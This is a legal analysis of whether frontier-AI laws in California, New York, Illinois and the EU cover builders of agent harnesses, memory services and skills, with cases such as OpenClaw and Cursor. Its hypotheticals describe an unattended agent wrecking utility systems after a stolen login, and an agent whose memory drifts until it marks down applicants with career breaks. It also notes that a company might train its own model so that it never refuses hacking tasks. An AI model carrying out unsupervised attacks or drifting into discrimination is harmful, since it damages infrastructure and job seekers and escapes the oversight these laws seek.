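New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its text and brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main changes were to replace the computing test for large developers with a revenue test and to cut maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous size. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, became law in July 2026.

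| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Act that makes someone a frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or begun to | Same as California | Trains a frontier model, or begins to |
| Computing power | The person "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount | Same as California | The training must use the threshold amount |
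| "Person" | Undefined | Includes a group acting in concert | Includes a group acting in concert |
| "Artificial intelligence model" | Defined as a kind of system | Same as California | Undefined |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the New York and Illinois definitions of "person", OpenClaw's contributors could count as a single group acting in concert, which settles the small doubt left by SB 53. The group would still need to have trained a model to qualify as a frontier developer. Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors each year from 2028, but the audit covers the developer's own compliance and doesn't give the auditor access to outside builders.

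Both laws require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and it covers only disclosures required by the same section, which requires them only from large frontier developers. The penalty clause looks wider because it applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without a current disclosure. A company that runs an open-weight frontier model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers for customers could be said to operate it. Neither law defines a "large frontier model", which suggests careless drafting more than a plan to regulate everyone who runs one.

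New York's law also leaves more room for later rules. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law and can consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety. The law does not expressly confine those extra requirements to frontier developers. A rule requiring harness builders to file reports would probably be hard to defend as implementing the law, because the law's duties all fall on others, but this will remain uncertain until the office writes its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no comparable general power.

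### Is an agent an "artificial intelligence model"?

The best argument that SB 53 applies to harness builders begins with the law's definition of an "artificial intelligence model". This is a machine-based "system" with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition fits a working agent better than it fits a file of weights. OpenClaw acts with some autonomy, and it influences an environment when it deletes old backups.

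The odd fit has a historical explanation. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) traced the wording, which SB 1047 also used, to a separate bill that set a common definition of artificial intelligence for several California laws. That bill's drafters had combined existing definitions, all of which described systems. Howard concluded that SB 1047 therefore failed to cover models at all. Someone could use the same evidence to argue that SB 53 covers builders, because if a "model" is really a system, then OpenClaw together with the model inside it is a "model".

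If a court accepted this broad definition, OpenClaw with a frontier model inside might count as a frontier model, because the combination is general in its output and adaptable to many tasks, and part of it was trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. But the law would still apply only to a person who trained the combination, and only the upstream developer has trained any part of it. OpenClaw's contributors connected an already trained model to other software.

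The rest of SB 53 also fits this reading badly. Its definition of "deploy" mentions combining a frontier model with "other software", which makes little sense if the model already includes the software around it. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, which helps the argument a little. But those purposes include sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and the California Legislature also found that models from such companies might require "additional legislation" later. A court would struggle to conclude that the legislature had already covered companies with no model of their own.

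The argument has less textual support in Illinois, because SB 315 doesn't define "artificial intelligence model". It defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to another Illinois law and uses "artificial intelligence model" in its ordinary sense.

### Is a harness a "material modification"?

A second argument relies on how the laws count computing power. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A harness that lets a model break into networks it couldn't break into before is surely a material modification in the everyday sense.

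But the clause is part of a calculation of the total computing power that went into a model, and writing a harness adds almost nothing to that total. Automated methods add more. Lin and colleagues had an agent rewrite a harness over ten rounds, and each round required running a model on dozens of tasks. That computing power is still used to run a model, and the amount would have to grow enormously to approach 10^26 operations.

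The neighbouring words also count against the argument, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, and courts commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the clause counts modifications "applied to the model", and a harness leaves the model unchanged. Even if a court disagreed on all of this, it would only have found that the model is a frontier model, which in most cases it was already, and the builder still wouldn't have trained it.

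### Builders that train an open-weight model further

The one doubtful case is a builder that downloads an open-weight model and trains it heavily. The builder has done some training, since it adjusts the weights, but it is unclear whether it can be a frontier developer when someone else supplied much of the computing power.

SB 53 can support two readings. On the first, only the builder's own computing counts, because the definition refers to what "the person has used". On the second, the builder inherits the earlier training, because the definition refers back to the law's threshold, and the threshold counts the original training run along with what came later. The two readings give different answers in some cases:

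| Operations in the original training | Operations in the builder's training | Frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Frontier developer if both count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No |

Each reading has an awkward result. In the third row, counting both the original company's computing and the builder's would turn a small company into a frontier developer after a small amount of fine-tuning on a very large open-weight model, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to spare such companies. In the second row, counting only the builder's own computing leaves a frontier model with no frontier developer, because the original company stopped below 10^26 and the builder added too little. Nobody then has to report on the model.

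The first reading fits the wording of the California and New York laws better, since "the person has used" would otherwise add very little. The Illinois law, SB 315, leaves more room for the second reading. Under it, a frontier developer trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, and the law doesn't separately mention how much the person used. No court has ruled on either reading.

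Cursor, the coding tool, shows how a company that builds a harness can get into this position by also training models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining and Cursor's own training for the rest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 again for the next version, Composer 2.5, and trained it with reinforcement learning inside a simulated agent harness.

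Cursor's model was probably still well below the threshold. Synopticon Research unofficially estimated the total cost of Composer 2, including Moonshot's share, at $35 million to $44 million. At the chip price assumed above, that would buy around 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The estimate could be far off, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about three for the model to reach the threshold.

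Cursor's later models may change whether it counts as a frontier developer. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which would give Cursor access to a very large supply of chips. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards Cursor's in determining whether Cursor is "large". SpaceX's training runs don't automatically become Cursor's, but Cursor could become a frontier developer by taking part in one. Its announcement describes a new version of Grok, SpaceX's model, as an early look at what the two companies can build together.

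Among the five example builders, the security-testing company has the most obvious reason to follow Cursor and train its own model. That model would not refuse hacking tasks, and nobody could cut off the company's access to it. The company would need to spend roughly $140 million on training before it was clearly a frontier developer on either reading.

### Outside software in the definitions of deployment and harm

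The three laws address outside software as part of the upstream developer's responsibilities. They define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An upstream developer that opens its API to harness builders is therefore deploying the model, and must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

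The definition doesn't specify who deploys the model. When the security-testing company lets its clients use a rented model through its harness, it too makes a frontier model available to a third party. It can therefore deploy a frontier model in the legal sense without having to file a report, because the reporting duty applies to frontier developers.

The upstream developer must publish when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If an outside harness doubles what the model can do six months later, the developer can leave its published assessment unchanged because it has not released anything. The ban on frontier developers making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may limit this, although the laws excuse statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew about the harness and kept saying its model lacked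 those capabilities would have trouble relying on that excuse.

The other mention of outside software is an exclusion. A catastrophic risk does not include harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, the security company's harness might include a hand-written network scanner that crashes a hospital's equipment because of a programming error. If the model only wrote a summary for the client, it did not materially contribute to the harm, and the exclusion applies. If the model chose the target and wrote the attack, its contribution was material, even though it needed the harness to do so.

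Harm involving a capability-bearing harness therefore usually still falls within the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, while the duties stay with the upstream developer. The New York law allows a large frontier developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, but this defence doesn't make the harness's builder liable. Any liability for the builder would have to come from other law, which all three laws leave in place.

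### An incident inside an outside harness

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder steals a client's login for the security company's harness and, over a weekend, runs it against the billing systems of several electricity suppliers. The agent works unattended and destroys records and equipment worth $1.2 billion. Nobody is hurt.

The upstream developer has to report "critical safety incidents", and this incident fits only one of the four types, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It fits because the damage exceeds $1 billion and the model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The other three types do not fit because nobody stole or tampered with the model's weights, no loss of control injured anyone, and the model did not deceive the developer. If the damage had been $900 million, or if the intruder had carefully checked and approved each command, none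 of the four types would have fitted.

A developer might also argue that the risk wasn't foreseeable. Perhaps it had tested the model in its own harness, found that the model couldn't attack such a network, and never heard of the security company. This is a serious argument when the other harness adds a great deal to the model's abilities. But developers know in general that better software can make their models more capable. OpenAI acknowledged this when it described its hacking results for GPT-5 as likely lower bounds. A developer that publishes a warning like that can't easily call the outcome unforeseeable, though it may still dispute whether the particular risk was foreseeable.

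If this was a critical safety incident, the upstream developer must report it, because each law requires a developer to report such incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The security company and the client have no such duty, and none of the three laws requires them to tell the upstream developer.

The timing shows why this matters. Say the client finds the agent's transcripts on its own server on day 3 and informs the security company. The two of them now know what happened and keep quiet. Investigators contact the upstream developer on day 40. California gives it 15 days from discovery, until day 55. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, until day 43. The upstream developer meets every deadline, and the states hear about the attack about six weeks or more after the companies with the best evidence did. (If there were still an imminent risk of death or serious injury,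 the developer would have only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.)

The upstream developer might discover the attack sooner on its own. Every prompt passed through its servers, so its records contained much of the attack from the first hour. But the security company's harness sends similar prompts during legitimate tests every week, and the developer may not be able to tell from the prompts whether a client gave permission or how much damage followed. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A court would have to decide whether a company has learned something that sits unread in its logs. If the model were open-weight and ran on the client's own hardware, the developer would have no logs to read and might learn of the attack only from the news.

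The security company could report the incident voluntarily, because each law sets up a reporting channel open to the public as well as to frontier developers. The Governor of California (2025) presented this channel as one of SB 53's main safety measures. The agencies must review reports from frontier developers, but they only "may" review reports from the public. A detailed report from the security company would count as a public report, even though its harness carried out the attack, so the agencies would not have to review it.

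An engineer who wanted to speak up would also have less protection at the security company than at the upstream developer. SB 53's special whistleblower rules bind frontier developers and protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The security company's engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves unchanged.

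### SB 1047 and modifications by outsiders

California's legislature had already considered a bill that addressed harnesses much more fully. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that year. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), included a category called a "covered model derivative". This category included copies of a covered model "combined with other software" and copies with modifications other than fine-tuning.

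The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to the model's capabilities by any means. Its examples included giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and integrating it into other software. These closely match the five builders' work, since a harness gives a model tools, a memory service gives it data, and a skill can do both. A harness that only calls a model over an API may not combine anything with a "copy" of it, but running an open-weight model inside OpenClaw clearly would.

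The bill nevertheless put the duties on the developer that trained the model, not on somebody who combined the model with a harness. Before training, the developer had to have a testing procedure and describe in detail how it assessed the risks of post-training modifications. Before release, it had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, and that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative.

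A builder could become a developer under SB 1047 only by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This rule made clear that when a company makes a small change to a very large open-weight model, the result is a derivative and the original developer remains responsible. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, which is partly why its treatment of heavy post-training is unclear.

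SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to another person in exchange for access to a developer's products. An upstream developer therefore could not have made harness builders accept that liability as a condition of using its API. SB 53 has no such rule, and New York's law preserves the developer's right to blame someone else.

Even so, SB 1047 had its own gap in incident reporting. Developers had to report incidents that affected the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer". An accident in a third party's harness on a third party's computer might have fallen outside both categories. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. Its drafters were therefore willing to regulate some companies other than developers, but they left out the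 builders of software.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the reference to combination with other software but dropped the definitions of derivatives and modifications. SB 1047 would have required an upstream developer to explain how it accounted for tools that outsiders might add. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but does not mention outside tools.

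### Possible changes, federal law and South Korea

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company falls within a definition, which is difficult when the definition depends on training compute. But the California Legislature framed the review around developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier", which leaves the department little room to propose a duty on harness builders. The legislature would have to pass any changes the department recommends.

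The federal government could narrow or displace the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine writes that California's and New York's could be prime targets. A successful challenge would remove upstream developers' duties without imposing any on builders, although a new federal statute could choose whom to regulate. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, already covers a wider group. It applies to "AI business operators", who include companies that offer products or services using AI that another company developed. The hosted memory service fits that description more easily than the volunteers behind a free download.

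## Model provider, system provider or component supplier in the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI products as well as the models inside them. Its Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in August 2024, and in July 2026 lawmakers amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mostly delays and simplifies its requirements. Unlike the three American state laws, the AI Act defines separate roles for the company behind a model, the company behind a product that contains a model, and the suppliers of parts, so a builder outside one role may fall within another. The Act applies to anyone who supplies the EU market, so being based in San Francisco does not exempt LangChain.

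A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws.

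A system provider does the same with an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" in very similar words, but in the AI Act they describe the whole product.

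A component supplier (the Act does not use this term) is a third party whose tool, service or other component is used in someone else's high-risk AI system. A company or person that only uses an AI system at work, like the owner of the small firm in the backup example, is a deployer.

| Builder | Most likely role | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Component supplier for its libraries and platform; system provider for Deep Agents | A library does nothing until a developer connects it to a model, while Deep Agents is close to a finished agent | Selling more finished agents under its own name |
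| OpenClaw | System provider | The project supplies a nearly complete assistant under its own name | A ruling that software without a model is not yet an AI system |
| Hosted memory service | Component supplier | It returns stored notes to other companies' agents | Using a model to choose or rewrite the notes, which could make its own software an AI system |
| skills.sh | None of the three for most listings | The author supplies the skill, and Vercel lists it | Skills that Vercel writes itself |
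| Security-testing company | System provider | It licenses a working agent under its own name | Training a model heavily, or renting one whose developer has excluded the EU |

### Does a powerful harness modify the model?

A downstream developer who adapts a general-purpose model can become the provider of the result, but the AI Act does not specify how much they have to change. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a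 third of 10^23 for any other.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. Cursor may be such a case. If its employee's account is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on one of its models as the original developer had, or about nine times what the EU measure requires. The model probably still fell well short of California's threshold.

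None of the five example builders trains anything on that scale. But the measure is only indicative, and the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that other criteria could also show a significant change. So one could argue, as under SB 53, that the security-testing company modifies a model if its harness lets the model break into networks it couldn't break into before. The argument is stronger here because the EU test is directly about capabilities and risk.

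The purposes of the law also support this argument. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that legal duties should follow four things, including control over the AI and the ability to foresee harm. The security company controls its harness and is best placed to foresee what a model can do inside it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as having systemic risk.

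The company has put other software around the model without modifying it, and the AI Act classes the result as an AI system. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces the recital under which models "require the addition of further components", such as a user interface, to become AI systems. If adding components counted as modifying the model, every company that built a chatbot would have to ask whether it had become a model provider. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, uses a customer-facing chatbot as its example of integration without material modification.

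The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model as such, which leaves some doubt about where the model ends. Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), and found that definitions of a model were scarcer and less consistent than definitions of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus everything else, including the interface. Under that definition, a harness is clearly outside the model. They also describe a Chinese criminal case about AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible because it found that the software around the model had elicited this material.

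The wording strongly favours the reply. The reply also fits the duties that come with a modification, which are mainly to document the changes and any new training data, because a harness has no training data to document. It is weaker as policy, because a company that uses enough computing power to train a model to write better contracts could become a model provider, while a company whose harness makes network attacks possible without any training could not. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) criticises such thresholds more broadly, arguing that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Commission could choose a different measure, but to reach harnesses it would also have to change what counts as modifying a model.

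An outside harness could still affect the upstream developer's legal position. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. If someone showed that a modest model matched the most advanced ones when given the right tools, the Commission might have grounds to designate it. If it did, the upstream developer would have the extra duties, not the harness's builder.

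### Models whose developers have excluded the EU

There is one way to become a model provider without training or modifying a model. Suppose an American developer rents out a model on terms that clearly prohibit its distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If a security-testing company builds its harness around the model anyway and licenses the product to a bank in Frankfurt, the security company is the model's provider under the European Commission's guidelines.

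If the American developer had said nothing about the EU, it would have remained the provider, and the model would have entered the EU market along with the product. The exception prevents a model from being sold in the EU with nobody responsible for it. It also protects an upstream developer that has made a real effort to stay out of the EU market.

The security company would then need to document the training and testing of a model it has only used through an API, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of the training data. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It couldn't do most of this without the upstream developer's help, so the exception is a strong reason to read the developer's terms before selling in Europe.

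The exception fits OpenClaw badly because its users choose the model. The foundation hasn't integrated any particular model into what it supplies, and a user who connects an excluded model for private use isn't selling anything. The exception's legal basis is also open to challenge, because the Act's definition of a provider covers someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the security company did neither. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

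### When a library becomes an AI system

A model without other software is not an AI system, and neither is a library without a model. A downloaded copy of LangChain's code, for example, cannot infer anything. It becomes part of an AI system when a developer connects it to a model and adds a way to receive input and act on it. If that developer supplies the agent to others under its own name, or uses it in its own business, it is the system provider. A customer that runs its agent on LangChain's platform is probably also the system provider, since it designed the agent and presents it as its own.

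OpenClaw is harder to classify because it comes with almost everything except the model. It is better seen as an AI system, with the foundation that looks after it as the likeliest provider, though neither the Commission nor a court has settled the point. The Act's definition refers to a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and OpenClaw's contributors designed the loop, the tools, the permissions and the chat interface to do that. One could argue instead that the project supplied only a large component and that the owner of the small firm completed the system by entering an API key. But on that reading, any vendor could avoid being a system provider by asking customers to bring their own key.

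The European Commission's general position on agents supports this view. It says that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will count as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the Commission describes its thinking on them as "only preliminary". *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result with more confidence. It treats an agent built on someone else's model as two regulated things, a model with one provider and a system with another.

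OpenClaw might also avoid being a provider because the Act defines placing a product on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Free products can qualify, but a nonprofit that is funded by donations and sells nothing could argue that it has no commercial activity. This argument might not be enough, because a company or person can also become a provider by "putting into service" a system. That includes supplying the system directly to a deployer for first use, and the definition doesn't mention commerce.

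The hosted memory service does not supply an agent. But if it used a language model to decide which notes to keep, that part of its software would itself infer outputs from inputs and might well be an AI system. A skill is text and perhaps a few scripts, so it is not an AI system, and Vercel does not become a provider by listing it. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model in an online repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the repository's host.

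### Rules for every agent and rules for high-risk uses

System providers must follow Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain practices. The European Commission identifies two as particularly relevant to agents, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and notes that developers may need to build in safeguards against them. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

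The Commission issued guidelines on Article 50's transparency duties in July 2026, and the duties began to apply on August 2 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). A provider must design an agent so that people who deal with it know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. With some exceptions, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also ensure that software can detect the output as artificial. The small firm's owner obviously knows that OpenClaw is an AI, but the firm's suppliers may not realize this if it starts emailing them about late deliveries.

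The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency. Osborne (2025) observes in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that this limits the exemption to minimal-risk systems, which have no obligations to be exempted from. OpenClaw's licence therefore gives it very little relief from the Act's rules on AI systems.

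Most of the Act's duties for system providers apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to set up risk management, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. The Omnibus postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

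The high-risk category does not correspond to catastrophic risk. It covers a recruiting agent with a weak model but does not list a harness for breaking into computer networks. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, but under Recital 55 a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. The security-testing company's product is therefore probably not high-risk.

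### The May 2026 draft guidelines

General assistants raise a different problem because their makers rarely specify a use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then count as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

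OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant that reads files and runs commands, so it can rank a folder of job applications without any new software. Unless the project's documentation clearly rules out this use, the draft could make its donation-funded foundation the provider of a high-risk system in December 2027, and the open-source licence would not protect it. Clear exclusions across the documentation and promotional material would be a simple precaution. The same applies to Deep Agents. The security-testing company faces less risk because it sells its product for one specific job.

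According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. In a hiring agent, for example, one program might summarise applications, a second score the summaries and a third book interviews with the top ten. Each might look harmless alone, but the Commission would assess the three together, so a company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work. The draft leaves open who the provider of the combination is when each part comes from a different company. The natural candidate is whoever joined the parts and chose the purpose, which in many cases will be the customer.

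Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a harder case, in which a company gives its staff a general agent with access to its internal systems and the agent begins to contribute to hiring decisions without being asked. The rules on changing a system's purpose assume that a person made the choice, so Schnurr considers them poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche had already concluded that agents don't fit neatly into the Act's categories and that much of the risk depends on how people deploy them.

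The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that consultation closed on July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it.

### Component suppliers and the open-source exemption

Article 25(4) contains the only duty in the AI Act aimed at companies like the hosted memory service. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk AI system. The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

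For example, a lender might build an agent that assesses loan applications and connect it to the memory service. The lender's system is high-risk, so from December 2027 the two companies would need an agreement under Article 25(4). It might cover how the service selects notes, how the lender can inspect or delete them, how much warning the lender gets before the selection software changes, and which logs each company keeps. Article 25(4) would not apply if the lender used the same service for an agent that orders office supplies. The company running the memory service may not be able to tell these uses apart, so it would be sensible for its standard contract to require customers to state whether they are building a high-risk system. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model contract terms.

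The exemption covers third parties that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, accessible to the public under a free and open-source licence. *Recital 89* says these suppliers should not have value-chain duties towards companies that use their work, and only encourages them to document what they publish. Without the exemption, a volunteer who published a free library might have to negotiate a contract with every bank that downloaded it.

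Osborne explains that a supplier who charges for a component or otherwise monetises it should not benefit from the exemption. Putting a component in an open repository is not monetisation in itself, but Recital 103 counts paid support and other services related to the component as monetisation, including services provided through a software platform. A regulator could reasonably regard LangChain's paid platform as a way of monetising its free libraries, although LangChain could answer that the libraries work without the platform and that most users never pay. LangChain should probably not rely on the exemption where a paying customer builds a high-risk system, and the exemption does not cover the platform itself in any case.

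OpenClaw has a much stronger claim to the exemption because it sells nothing. A skill's author can use the exemption only if the skill has a suitable licence, and publishing it in a public repository without one is not enough. An author who does so may technically need a written agreement with a company they have never heard of. Regulators seem unlikely to pursue such an author, but adding a suitable licence would remove the doubt.

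### When someone else becomes the provider

Responsibility for a system can pass from one company to another after sale. Under the European Commission's text of Article 25(1), a customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

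The change of purpose is the most relevant to general agents, and it requires no technical change. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and asks for a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the tool's purpose is to rank job candidates. It is much less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its human resources staff use the chat system only to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

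A skill can change a system's purpose in the same way. If the owner of the small firm installs a skill for screening applicants and OpenClaw's documentation clearly excludes that use, the owner becomes the provider. The skill's author wrote the procedure and may have advertised it for hiring, but the owner put it into the system. An author who sold a complete recruiting agent, or a consultant who installed the skill and offered the result to clients, would be in a different position.

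When responsibility passes to a new company, the original provider must cooperate with that company. Since the Omnibus, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing where relevant. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. By stating their exclusions plainly, OpenClaw and LangChain could therefore both keep their products out of the high-risk category and avoid having to help companies that ignore those exclusions.

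*Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The test therefore compares the system with its original assessment. Schnurr notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define that assessment, and that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to serve as a baseline.

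### Memory that changes behaviour after sale

This definition is hard to apply to memory, which can change what an agent does without anyone updating the software. Nannini and colleagues regard the accumulation of memory as a form of "adaptiveness after deployment", which the Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows. Legislators therefore expected this kind of change, and the question is whether the agent's provider planned for the particular change that occurred.

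The Act specifically allows for systems that continue to learn in ways their provider has determined beforehand. For example, a recruiting agent might learn from managers' comments on past shortlists. If the provider assessed this feature in advance, limited what the agent could learn and described those limits in the technical documentation, new notes within them are not a substantial modification.

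Now suppose the provider sold the agent without memory, and a customer connects it to the hosted memory service and fills it with employees' performance reviews. Schnurr considers a similar case in which an employer adds performance and attendance data and a video analysis tool to a recruiting system, then starts using it for internal promotions. He concludes that the combined changes would probably be a substantial modification. It is less certain that adding memory alone would be one, but if it affects the system's accuracy or fairness, the customer could well become the provider. The company running the memory service would still be a supplier because the customer chose to connect the two.

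In the hardest case, nobody connects anything new, but over a year the agent writes hundreds of notes to its memory and gradually begins to mark down applicants who have taken career breaks. It is hard to say that anyone modified the system, since the agent wrote the notes and the software worked as designed. But the system no longer behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, the provider failed earlier, when it sold an agent whose memory it could not monitor. A provider could reduce the problem by recording every change to memory, retesting the agent at intervals and keeping earlier versions that it can restore.

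A memory service can also cause drift by improving its own product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor updates a system that scores patients' surgical risk. Another vendor's alarm system uses those scores to set its thresholds, and it becomes less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if a memory service changed how it ranks notes, thousands of customers' agents might behave differently. Each lender or employer with a high-risk agent would have to work out whether its assessment was still valid, so the written agreement should require advance notice of such changes. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, which may settle some of these cases.

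None of this applies to agents outside the high-risk category. The security-testing company's harness might become much more capable if it accumulated a year of notes on how to defeat a particular kind of firewall, but Article 25 would not treat this as a substantial modification because the system was not already high-risk.

### Catastrophic risk

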